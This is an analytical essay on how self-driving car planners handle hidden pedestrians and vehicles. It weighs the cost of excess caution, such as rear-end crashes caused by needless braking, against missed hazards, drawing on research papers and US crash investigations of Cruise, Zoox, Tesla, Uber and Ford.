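A car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within a clear distance of 10 m from about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h), and within 2 m from about 2.7 m/s (10 km/h). At 50 km/h, it needs 23 m to stop.

The car doesn't have to slow down if the pedestrian is far enough to the side. Anyone who needs longer than *t* + *v*/(2*a*) seconds to reach the car's path will either appear early enough for it to stop or arrive after its front has passed. At 30 km/h this time is 1.2 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m in that time, and a child running at 10 km/h covers 3.3 m. A car that keeps those distances from the van can hold its speed, so the motorcyclist behind it doesn't have to react to a sudden stop. The pedestrian could still run into the side of the car, but slowing down would not prevent that either.

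### When cautious assumptions pile up

On a narrow street, the car cannot move over. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, simulated a car passing three parked motorhomes with 32.5 cm to spare, on a road with a 30 km/h limit. Their moderate assumptions were a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 1 s and braking of 6.5 m/s². Their extreme assumptions combined a very slow reaction, black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

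| Assumptions | Lowest permitted speed | Average speed past the motorhomes | Journey time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden people ignored | No extra limit | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Moderate | 0.46 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extreme | 0.0064 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

Under the extreme assumptions, the speed limit fell as low as about 23 metres an hour. Even with a single motorhome a metre away, it was below 0.01 m/s, or 36 metres an hour. Each assumption is possible on its own, but ice that stops a car from braking would also stop a pedestrian from sprinting. The planner that expected every traffic light on its route to fail made the same mistake of assuming that individually possible events would all happen together.

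The moderate assumptions are harder to dismiss, but they still bring the car almost to a standstill, partly because of the reaction time. A car obeying the limit always takes at least 1 s to reach the danger point, while a pedestrian 32.5 cm from its path needs about 0.2 s. The pedestrian can get there first, and the permitted speed keeps falling until the front sensors can see round the motorhome. Even with this precaution, a running child or an icy road could still lead to a collision.

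Graubohm and colleagues concluded that this way of driving was unsuitable because the car braked in an "extremely uncomfortable manner" before every motorhome. They simulated oncoming traffic but describe no vehicle behind the car, so their results show the delay but not the risk of being hit from behind.

### Ruling out the unreasonable

The technology company Mobileye takes a different approach in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed. Under RSS, a car must allow for a road user in any hidden place, moving at any possible speed, except in two kinds of situation that the rules define as unreasonable. In the first, the hidden road user is moving faster than a limit set for that place. The second could arise only if someone had already broken the rules.

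Without the first exception, a car could never pull out of a side road beside a building, because a vehicle hidden on the main road could always be going fast enough to hit it. The second exception deals with motorways, where the car in front may hide a stationary vehicle. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, so it would have to follow 1.5 s behind to avoid hitting the stationary vehicle, and drivers often follow much more closely. RSS lets the car assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead.

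A child behind a parked car, an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is a harder case. They treat it the same way, letting the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly cut in front of it. A 2018 Mobileye document adds two conditions. The car escapes responsibility only if it stops accelerating once the pedestrian is visible and its average speed from then until the impact is lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with Mobileye's objection to defensive driving, because the second condition could require speeds below 10 km/h beside parked cars.

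Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that nobody would collide if everyone followed the rules, even if some of them were hidden from view. But a four-year-old cannot follow them. If she runs out and is hit, the rules may clear the manufacturer of responsibility, but she still bears the injury. Defining what is reasonable in this way shifts risk onto her and gives the passengers and the traffic behind a faster, smoother journey. Graubohm and colleagues explain that German law lets drivers trust adults, but not children, to obey traffic rules. In practice, even careful drivers rarely crawl past every parked car.

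As in the earlier braking model, excluding the child could still be right if children run out rarely enough. But calling a situation unreasonable gives no estimate of how often children run out or how much harm slowing for them would do. Graubohm and colleagues complain that Mobileye has not disclosed the assumptions behind its conditions or how it assesses the remaining risk.

Both groups want someone other than the manufacturer to decide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set the model's parameters, and Graubohm and colleagues call for a public debate, since one company's choice governs a whole fleet. Current rules give little help. The EU requires an automated car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who comes out from behind an obstruction. Slowing by that much takes 1.4 s with a 0.5 s reaction and braking of 6 m/s², but a pedestrian a metre from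 the car's path can step into it in 0.6 s.

### Weighting phantoms by likelihood

The planner in *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) scores the risk from hidden vehicles at each point on the car's route, whereas worst-case planning treats every possible hidden vehicle as certain to exist. It assumes that a hidden vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden stretch of lane and to have any speed up to a maximum. Each point's score depends on how many of those combinations of position and speed would let the vehicle reach it, and the score is higher if the hidden stretch is long. High scores lower the car's speed limit, but only to a fixed minimum, so the car accepts some risk to avoid freezing in place.

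They ran 500 simulations in each of five scenes, in which a vehicle or pedestrian emerged from the hidden area.

| Scene | Collisions, hidden traffic ignored | Collisions, risk scores | Runs frozen, worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 6.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 10.0% | 97.8% |

The worst-case planner had no collisions, but in scene 5 it rarely got through. Scene 3 gives a fairer comparison because no planner got stuck there. The planner that ignored hidden traffic took 8.8 s, the one with risk scores 13.0 s, and the worst-case planner 21.6 s. The first 4.2 s of delay reduced the collision rate by 7.2 percentage points, and the next 8.7 s reduced it by only 1.4. That last reduction might still be worthwhile, but Park and colleagues describe no traffic behind the car, so the comparison leaves out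 any harm that slower driving might cause. The risk scores also rest on assumptions about hidden vehicles rather than counts of how often one emerges, so they are not measured probabilities.

A planner can also cap the probability of hitting a hidden person. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) simulated a car approaching a junction from many distances and at many speeds, and stored its chance of getting through safely in each case. On the road, the car drives normally while that chance is above a target. When the chance falls below the target, the planner makes the smallest change in acceleration that will raise it fast enough. Sometimes this means speeding up, because a car that is already well into the junction may be safer leaving than stopping.

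Wang and colleagues compared this method with a worst-case controller that braked whenever it detected any hidden risk, using 50 trials for each starting position and speed. Over the three starts in their main results, the car collided in an average of 1.3% of trials with either method. The new method took 21 s on average and the worst-case controller 36 s. However, 50 trials are too few to detect a small difference in safety, and the target allowed a 5% or 10% chance of a collision, which is far too high for a real street. The only other road users were pedestrians, who stepped out from behind a truck every few seconds.

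Another worst-case planner in the same tests hit pedestrians in 6% to 18% of trials. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate model of how the car moved. Assuming the worst about pedestrians did not protect against that error.

### Remembering what the car has already seen

A planner that assumes at every moment that a vehicle is hidden just out of view ignores what the car has already observed. A vehicle approaching at 14 m/s from 7 m behind a corner would come into view within half a second. If nothing appears in that time, the planner can rule that vehicle out. By repeating this reasoning, it keeps track of where a vehicle could still be hidden. This helps most when the car can also see the far end of the hidden area, because otherwise new vehicles may keep entering it.

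Van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, combine this tracking with penalties for driving close to anything the car might hit. The penalty for a possible hidden road user peaks at 110, compared with 1,300 for a visible one. They set these weights by hand. In three simulated scenes, they compared their planner with one that ignored hidden traffic:

- When a pedestrian emerged between parked cars, the tracking planner had already cut its speed by 65% and stopped. The other planner swerved past with 30 cm to spare.
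- When a car came from behind a building, the tracking planner had slowed to 1.5 m/s and let it pass. The other planner braked harder and missed it by 20 cm.
- When a motorcycle appeared from behind a truck, the tracking planner was already stationary. The other planner hit the motorcycle.

These results favour planning for hidden road users over ignoring them, but they do not show how much the tracking contributed, because no planner used phantoms without tracking. The planner's assumptions also matched the test unusually well. It assumed that pedestrians walk at up to 0.84 m/s, and the simulated pedestrian walked at exactly that speed. A running child would have been outside the reachable set. Van der Ploeg and colleagues also do not mention any traffic following the car.

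### Learning from other drivers

Another driver may be able to see what the car cannot. If the car in the next lane slows before a crossing, there may be a pedestrian in front of it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, update the probability of a hidden pedestrian using Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance that the driver would act this way if a pedestrian were there.

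They estimate that chance by assuming that drivers usually choose actions with a low cost to themselves, counting safety, comfort and lost time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of a pedestrian the car cannot see, and that a neighbouring driver slows 90% of the time if a pedestrian is there and 10% of the time if not. If the driver slows, the probability of a pedestrian rises to 32%. If the driver keeps going, it falls to 0.6%. Relying on the second figure is riskier, because the driver may be distracted. If distraction means that drivers slow for only half of all pedestrians, the true figure is 2.8%, nearly five times as high.

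Sun and colleagues simulated one crossing, with and without a pedestrian. When a pedestrian was present, their planner began slowing after the neighbouring driver did, while a planner that ignored the possibility of a pedestrian braked hard but too late. When there was no pedestrian, their planner kept up its speed, while a conservative planner slowed down anyway. Their planner was therefore cautious mainly when there was a reason to be, which is what designers want. But the simulated neighbouring driver was attentive and had a clear view. The only other vehicle drove alongside, so the simulation did not test whether traffic behind the car was safer too.

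### Keeping a safe stop available

The car will usually see more in a second or two, and a worst-case planner that ignores this can keep it waiting unnecessarily. If hidden traffic may travel at 15 m/s and the planner looks 3 s ahead, any hidden vehicle within 45 m could reach the junction in that time, so the planner may not let the car enter. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models this as a pursuit game in which a hidden vehicle tries to cause a collision and the car can react only after seeing it. The car may proceed as long as it could still avoid a collision whenever the hidden vehicle appeared.

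Zhang and Fisac compared a new planner with an older worst-case planner in a handful of simulated runs, with other traffic ahead, crossing or oncoming. The older planner always froze at a junction partly hidden by parked trucks. The new one approached slowly, then accelerated through if a crossing vehicle appeared late enough, or stopped and waited if one appeared earlier. On a two-lane road, the older planner stayed behind a slow truck indefinitely, while the new one dropped back to get a better view and overtook when it could.

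Nyberg and colleagues build a similar idea into a contingency planner, which chooses a plan together with a way out of it. Every 0.2 s it generates many possible speed profiles and checks each against two conditions:

1. The profile must avoid a collision if visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody emerges from hiding.
2. At the end of each stage, full braking must still avoid every position that visible or hidden traffic could reach.

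It then picks the smoothest and fastest profile that passes. If none passes, the car carries out the stop the planner checked in the previous round.

One test compared three versions of a planner on a car doing 14 m/s towards the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. By the stopping formula, a car with a 0.2 s delay and braking of 5 m/s² can stop within 15 m only if it is going no faster than about 11.3 m/s. The first version ignored hidden traffic, kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. The second version added a safety filter, a separate check that overrides the planner when a hidden vehicle could cause a collision. It made an emergency stop in time, but it also braked hard when the road was empty, then accelerated sharply until the filter intervened again. The third version, the contingency planner, slowed down early and could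 stop without the filter.

The last two versions allowed for the same hypothetical vehicle, so the erratic braking came from considering it too late rather than from considering it at all. However, the guarantee assumes that hidden traffic follows the rules, so it doesn't resolve the question of the excluded child. Contingency planning also helps less beside a parked van than on a hill, because a child can step out faster than the car can react. Beside the van, the car must still either crawl past or accept some risk.

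### The vehicle behind

Nyberg and colleagues assume that all other traffic is ahead of the car, so their simulation cannot show how early slowing would benefit a driver behind it. A rough calculation suggests that the benefit could be large. Suppose the car and a motorcyclist behind it are both travelling at 14 m/s, and the motorcyclist reacts after 1 s and can brake at 6 m/s². If the car brakes to a stop at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 10.7 m. If the car slows to 11.3 m/s at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 1.5 m. A motorcyclist who started 8 m behind would hit the car in the first case but still be about 6.5 m behind it in the second.

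None of the occlusion planners treats this difference as a safety issue. Zhang and Fisac point out that other traffic may hit a stopped car, and their planner does not treat a stop in a junction or an oncoming lane as safe. But it does treat a stop in the car's own lane as safe, regardless of what is behind the car. These experiments include no following traffic, so they can measure delay and collisions with hidden road users, but not net safety.

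Most of them also exaggerate the benefit of caution by putting somebody in the hidden area every time. Leaving out the motorcyclist hides some of the harm caution can do. A fair test would have people step out and vehicles follow closely about as often as each happens on real streets.

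## What happens when a car brakes for false hazards, and when it is tuned to ignore them?

There is often somebody behind the car on real roads, but not in most tests of occlusion planners. US investigators have recorded what happens when a car brakes hard for no good reason. They have also investigated cars whose designers made them slow to brake for anything doubtful, to avoid needless braking. All these cases concern false hazards, so they cannot settle whether a car should plan for a pedestrian who might be behind a van.

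### Cruise: braking because of the vehicle behind

In December 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three rear-end collisions. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), in each collision a Cruise car with a safety driver at the wheel braked hard in response to another road user approaching fast from behind.

A planner may brake if it predicts that the vehicle behind will swing out and cut in front, even though braking makes a rear-end collision more likely. Cruise listed three causes of the unexpected braking: the software sometimes mispredicted the path of a vehicle following closely, the sensors became less precise when that vehicle was very near, and the car sometimes reacted wrongly to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the vehicle behind.

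NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, covers 7,632 hard-braking events involving Cruise vehicles. Investigators selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, not by whether the braking was appropriate, so the total can include necessary stops. NHTSA concluded that the vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The investigation also covered a separate problem, Cruise vehicles that became immobile in traffic.

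In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its US vehicles, although it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It had already updated the software, and it counted eight possibly related collisions instead of ten. Cruise also said it had shown NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

That comparison is hard to assess, because Cruise's report gives neither the rates nor the names of the human-driver datasets. Even if it is correct, it concerns how often cars brake, not how much harm follows. The person behind may find a human driver's sudden stop easier to anticipate if both can see the reason for it. The comparison is also only with human drivers, not with other versions of the software. Cruise said its updates had significantly reduced unexpected braking, so the old software could have been better than a human driver and still worse than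 the new version. Whether the new version was safer overall depends on whether it also missed more real hazards, which neither Cruise nor NHTSA reported.

### Zoox: two motorcycles in five days

Two April 2024 crashes that Zoox described in its recall filing show more clearly how a mistaken prediction can injure someone. Both involved Zoox test vehicles driving themselves with a safety driver on board.

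On 24 April in Las Vegas, a motorcyclist behind a Zoox vehicle accelerated, apparently to overtake it, just as the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. The motorcycle hit the rear of the car. Aviation analysts would call this kind of alert a nuisance rather than a false alarm, because the cyclist was real.

On 28 April in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the car. This is a clear case of induced harm, because by Zoox's own account there would have been no collision if the car had kept going.

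NHTSA's investigation began with these two crashes and eventually covered four. According to NHTSA, all four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. In March 2025 Zoox recalled the software, which 258 vehicles had used, and acknowledged that it may have "reacted over-cautiously" in some circumstances. Of the crashes in these files, the Las Vegas one therefore comes closest to showing harm from excess caution about a real road user, but Zoox did not explain whether its engineers had set too wide a margin or the software had misjudged the cyclist's path.

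Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the collisions were not severe. It had put temporary measures in place within a day of each crash, then updated the test vehicles in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November. Zoox reported that neither problem occurred again after 28 April, but this is weak evidence that the permanent fix worked, because the temporary measures were already in place and the fleet was small.

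### Tesla: thousands of complaints and no crashes

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla ended without a recall. It began in February 2022 and covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners complained of "phantom braking," in which the car slowed suddenly on a fast road with nothing in front of it, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. This happened while they were using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, or Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance features. These slowdowns were separate from automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent.

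NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) counts about 25,900 unique reports from owners and Tesla's records, and no collisions. Some of the data matched the timing of Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Better software probably explains part of the fall. But complaints had also surged whenever the problem was in the news, so less publicity may explain some of it too.

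NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case did not mean the agency had found the cars free of safety defects.

| | Cruise | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 1,194 | 258 | 695,000 |
| What NHTSA counted | 7,632 hard-braking events, justified or not | 4 collisions | About 25,900 reports |
| Crashes linked to the braking | 10 | 4 | None identified |
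| Crashes with injuries | 4 | 3 | None identified |
| Outcome | Recall, August 2024 | Recall, March 2025 | Closed without recall, June 2026 |

### Why the same mistake had different results

The Tesla slowdowns were usually milder. A typical report described a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. A loss of 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², roughly half that of a hard stop. The extremes range from gentle braking, at 10 mph lost in three seconds, to nearly the limit of tyre grip, at 20 mph lost in one second.

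The vehicles behind were also further away. Suppose a Tesla travelling at 70 mph (31 m/s) loses 15 mph over two seconds, with another car two seconds (63 m) behind. The gap shrinks by about 7 m during the slowdown and then by another 7 m every second. If neither driver did anything, they would collide after about ten seconds. In contrast, suppose a city car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² with a motorcyclist 5 m behind. If the rider reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the motorcycle still hits the car a third of a second after the rider starts braking.

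Tesla drivers had time to intervene. NHTSA found that they typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and that the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. Someone was also at the wheel in both of Zoox's April crashes, but there is hardly any time to override a hard stop when a motorcycle is close behind. In a driverless robotaxi, no one on board can override the braking at all.

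Phantom braking on a highway can still be dangerous. In the example above, a car following only 10 m behind the Tesla would hit it after about two and a half seconds if nobody reacted. The absence of crashes therefore depended partly on other drivers keeping their distance.

### Why there is still no rate of harm

To compare needless braking with missed hazards, a designer would want to know the expected harm of one unnecessary braking event:

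P(someone is close behind) × P(they hit the car, given that they are close) × average harm of such a crash.

None of the three investigations gives this figure. Cruise's record shows 10 crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events, or one per 763, but an unknown number of those events were justified stops. If only a tenth were unnecessary and all ten crashes followed unnecessary braking, the rate would be one crash per 76 unnecessary brakings. The invented 2% chance of a rear impact in the earlier braking model would match Cruise's record only if about 500 of the 7,632 events were unnecessary.

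The Zoox summary gives the number of collisions but not how often the cars braked hard. The Tesla file counts only complaints, and many drivers whose cars slowed for a second or two will not have complained. But if each report described one slowdown and every crash was reported, zero crashes in 25,900 reports makes a crash rate above about one in 8,600 slowdowns unlikely. Unreported slowdowns would make the true rate even lower. So if most of Cruise's ten crashes did follow needless braking, needless hard braking by its cars in cities was probably at least ten times as likely to end in a crash as a Tesla slowdown on a highway.

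Even a precise rate would leave out the benefits of hard braking. Some of Cruise's hard stops must have prevented collisions, perhaps fatal ones, and NHTSA did not count those stops. Software tuned to brake less readily would have caused fewer rear-end crashes but might have missed some of the real hazards.

### Tempe: one second added to avoid false alarms

Uber built a delay into its self-driving test cars to prevent needless braking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

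| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle, not on a path into the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between vehicle and unknown object, either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
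| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle fully in the car's path; recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Delay ended; sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The software lost most of the available time before the delay began. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it could no longer determine which way she was moving. It assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

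Allowing for more uncertainty would have helped here. The software had changed its classification several times in three seconds, a sign that its predictions were unreliable, yet it kept planning around one prediction at a time. A planner that assumed any unidentified object in the road could move at walking pace in any direction would probably have slowed the car several seconds earlier. It would also have slowed for harmless objects beside the road, so Uber would have had to decide how many needless slowdowns to accept.

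Uber called the delay "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. Uber told NTSB investigators that it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

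At 43 mph, the delay used up 19 of the roughly 22 m that were left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had begun to brake at once, within Uber's existing limits, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast. With that change as well, and with braking still capped at 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. She might also have had time to walk clear.

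The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get past without being hit, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

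Uber's last safeguard was the operator, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. She was looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. The delay made safety depend on the operator's attention, in a job where it is difficult to stay attentive.

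Uber had some reason to worry about sudden stops. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB did not report how many of the 25 followed needless braking. Even preventing all of them might not have justified a design that failed to brake for one pedestrian.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. The delay had reduced false alarms only by making the car miss hazards, yet Uber reported no increase in false alarms after the change. That is encouraging, but Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs 9 m to stop from 25 mph and 29 m from 45 mph, so at the higher speed it has to decide whether to brake for objects when they are much further away. Uber had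 also rewritten the software that tracks pedestrians and predicts their movements. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car stopped in time.

### Ford: ignoring stationary vehicles at highway speed

Many ordinary cars involve a similar trade-off. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two night-time crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car in the middle lane of a highway and killed its driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver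 braked before the impact.

BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control to keep its distance from other traffic. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is going faster than 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Radar is good at measuring an object's speed, but a bridge support or an overhead sign can produce an echo like that of a stopped car. At higher speeds, the car has to tell them apart from further away, where its sensors are less reliable. Ford told investigators that it wanted to avoid false alarms and the effect of sudden phantom braking on surrounding traffic.

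Some invented numbers help explain why this appealed to the designers. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every stationary vehicle in its lane, and the sensors mistake one in a thousand of them for a car. The car would brake needlessly ten times for each real hazard. By the reasoning of the earlier braking model, that could still be worthwhile, since hitting a stopped car at 75 mph is likely to kill somebody and most drivers following on an open highway can cope with a brief slowdown. It is no longer worthwhile if the needless braking is hard and the traffic behind is close.

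Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and Ford's works up to the car's top speed. It brakes only when the radar and camera together indicate a hazard with high confidence. The forward collision warning has a lower threshold because a needless chime does less harm than a needless emergency stop. A planner that weighs risks would also act at a lower probability of a hazard when the response does less harm if mistaken.

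In Philadelphia, neither threshold produced a useful response. The camera registered no threat. The combined radar and camera system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence was too low to trigger braking, and it requested a warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. As in Tempe, the software recognised the hazard too late for a lower threshold or any other braking rule to help much. Full braking from the moment of detection would have reduced the impact speed only from 72 mph to about 63. Adaptive cruise control might not have slowed for these cars even without the 65 mph cut-off, since it too would have had to recognise them first.

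Other people's choices mattered at least as much. The NTSB found that the driver in San Antonio was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and that the driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. Both relied too heavily on the automation. But the owner's manual did not mention that cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, and BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph.

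If a system cannot reliably recognise a stopped car at 75 mph, another remedy is to drive more slowly instead of ignoring stopped cars. The NTSB recommended federal guidelines that would include a maximum speed for each partial automation system, based on what it can do. It also judged that the Ford in Philadelphia would have been more likely to warn its driver earlier or reduce the impact at the 45 mph limit. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so its sensors don't have to recognise hazards from as far away. This reduces missed hazards without making the car brake at more shadows and signs. However, a car driving well below the speed of surrounding traffic can itself become a hazard to the vehicles behind.

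### A rule that tests for both errors

US regulators have tried to address both errors in one safety standard. In May 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on all new cars and other light vehicles. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires the brakes to come on when a collision is imminent with a vehicle ahead at any speed between about 6 and 90 mph, or with a pedestrian at up to about 45 mph. In track tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), the car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead.

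The rule also includes two tests for false activation, which 4activeSystems, a maker of test equipment, describes in its guide *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. In one, the car approaches a steel trench plate, the kind road crews lay over a hole. The plate is flat enough to drive over, but metal reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car drives between two vehicles that are outside its path.

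These tests can catch a badly designed system, but they give little information about how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary use. Even if a car drove over the plate 100 times without braking needlessly, its false-braking rate on such plates could still be about 3%. Neither test reproduces the conditions in NHTSA's own investigations, such as a highway with shadows across it or a motorcycle coming up fast from behind. The tests for missed hazards are much more demanding, so a manufacturer worried about passing has more reason to make the brakes more sensitive than less sensitive.

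The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US trade group for carmakers, objected on similar grounds. It asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule and later challenged it in court. The group argued that existing technology could not reliably avoid all contact at 62 mph. It also warned that cars built to meet the requirement would brake earlier than other drivers expected, causing more rear-end collisions. NHTSA made small technical changes in November 2024 but otherwise rejected the request.

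How much the warning about early braking matters depends on how much margin a manufacturer adds. By the NTSB's calculation, a car travelling at 62 mph on a dry road has to start braking at least 146 feet (45 m) before a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. At that speed, the car is 1.6 seconds from the vehicle, and an attentive driver would normally have started slowing long before. But a manufacturer that has to pass every test run will want the system to brake sooner, when the object is further away and, as Ford told investigators, the sensors are more likely to pick the wrong target. The warning will therefore matter less as sensors improve.

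Braking too late to avoid a crash can still save lives. The NTSB estimated that if the Ford in San Antonio had started to brake at the same 146 feet, it would have hit the stationary car at about 39 mph instead of 74. The NTSB cites research that puts the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for the higher speed and below 1% for the lower. The rule does not guarantee this benefit, because between 62 and 90 mph it requires the brakes to come on but not to reduce the speed by any particular amount.

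Manufacturers already fit some form of automatic emergency braking to nearly every new vehicle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have completed a voluntary programme covering vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The dispute is over how well the systems must work. Ford's system did well in the tests of its day, but the two main American programmes tested emergency braking for a stopped car only at speeds up to 25 mph.

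On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give most manufacturers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule, two years longer than the rule originally allowed. The press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, explains that 2025 model-year cars still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group found the decision especially puzzling because the government is also speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

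The public can comment on the proposal for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Counts of mistaken stops would be most useful if manufacturers also recorded how close the vehicle behind was and whether it hit the car.

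## Are self-driving cars hit from behind more often, and is caution the cause?

Crash reports rarely show whether a self-driving car's stop was a mistake, but they do show how often other vehicles hit these cars from behind. In California before 2020, test cars were hit from behind almost five times as often per mile as cars with human drivers. Much of that gap may have been due to where the test cars drove, and other drivers now seem to hit Waymo's driverless taxis about as often as they hit each other. Caution is part of the explanation, but some of that caution comes from obeying traffic law rather than overestimating danger.

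### California's test cars

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report every crash, however slight, and how far their cars drove in autonomous mode. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, used the reports up to March 2020. Struck-from-behind crashes, in which another road user hits the rear of the car, made up 73% of crashes in autonomous mode. Goodall counted a crash as autonomous even if the safety driver had taken over just before it.

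Earlier researchers had mostly compared California's reports with police records, which leave out minor bumps. Goodall instead used data from cameras and motion sensors installed in the cars of more than 3,500 American drivers between 2012 and 2014, which also recorded crashes that nobody reported. The sample included unusually many young and old drivers, so Goodall adjusted the figures to match the ages of US drivers.

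| Vehicles | Struck from behind, per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All test cars | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise, mostly in central San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo, mostly in suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, everywhere | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
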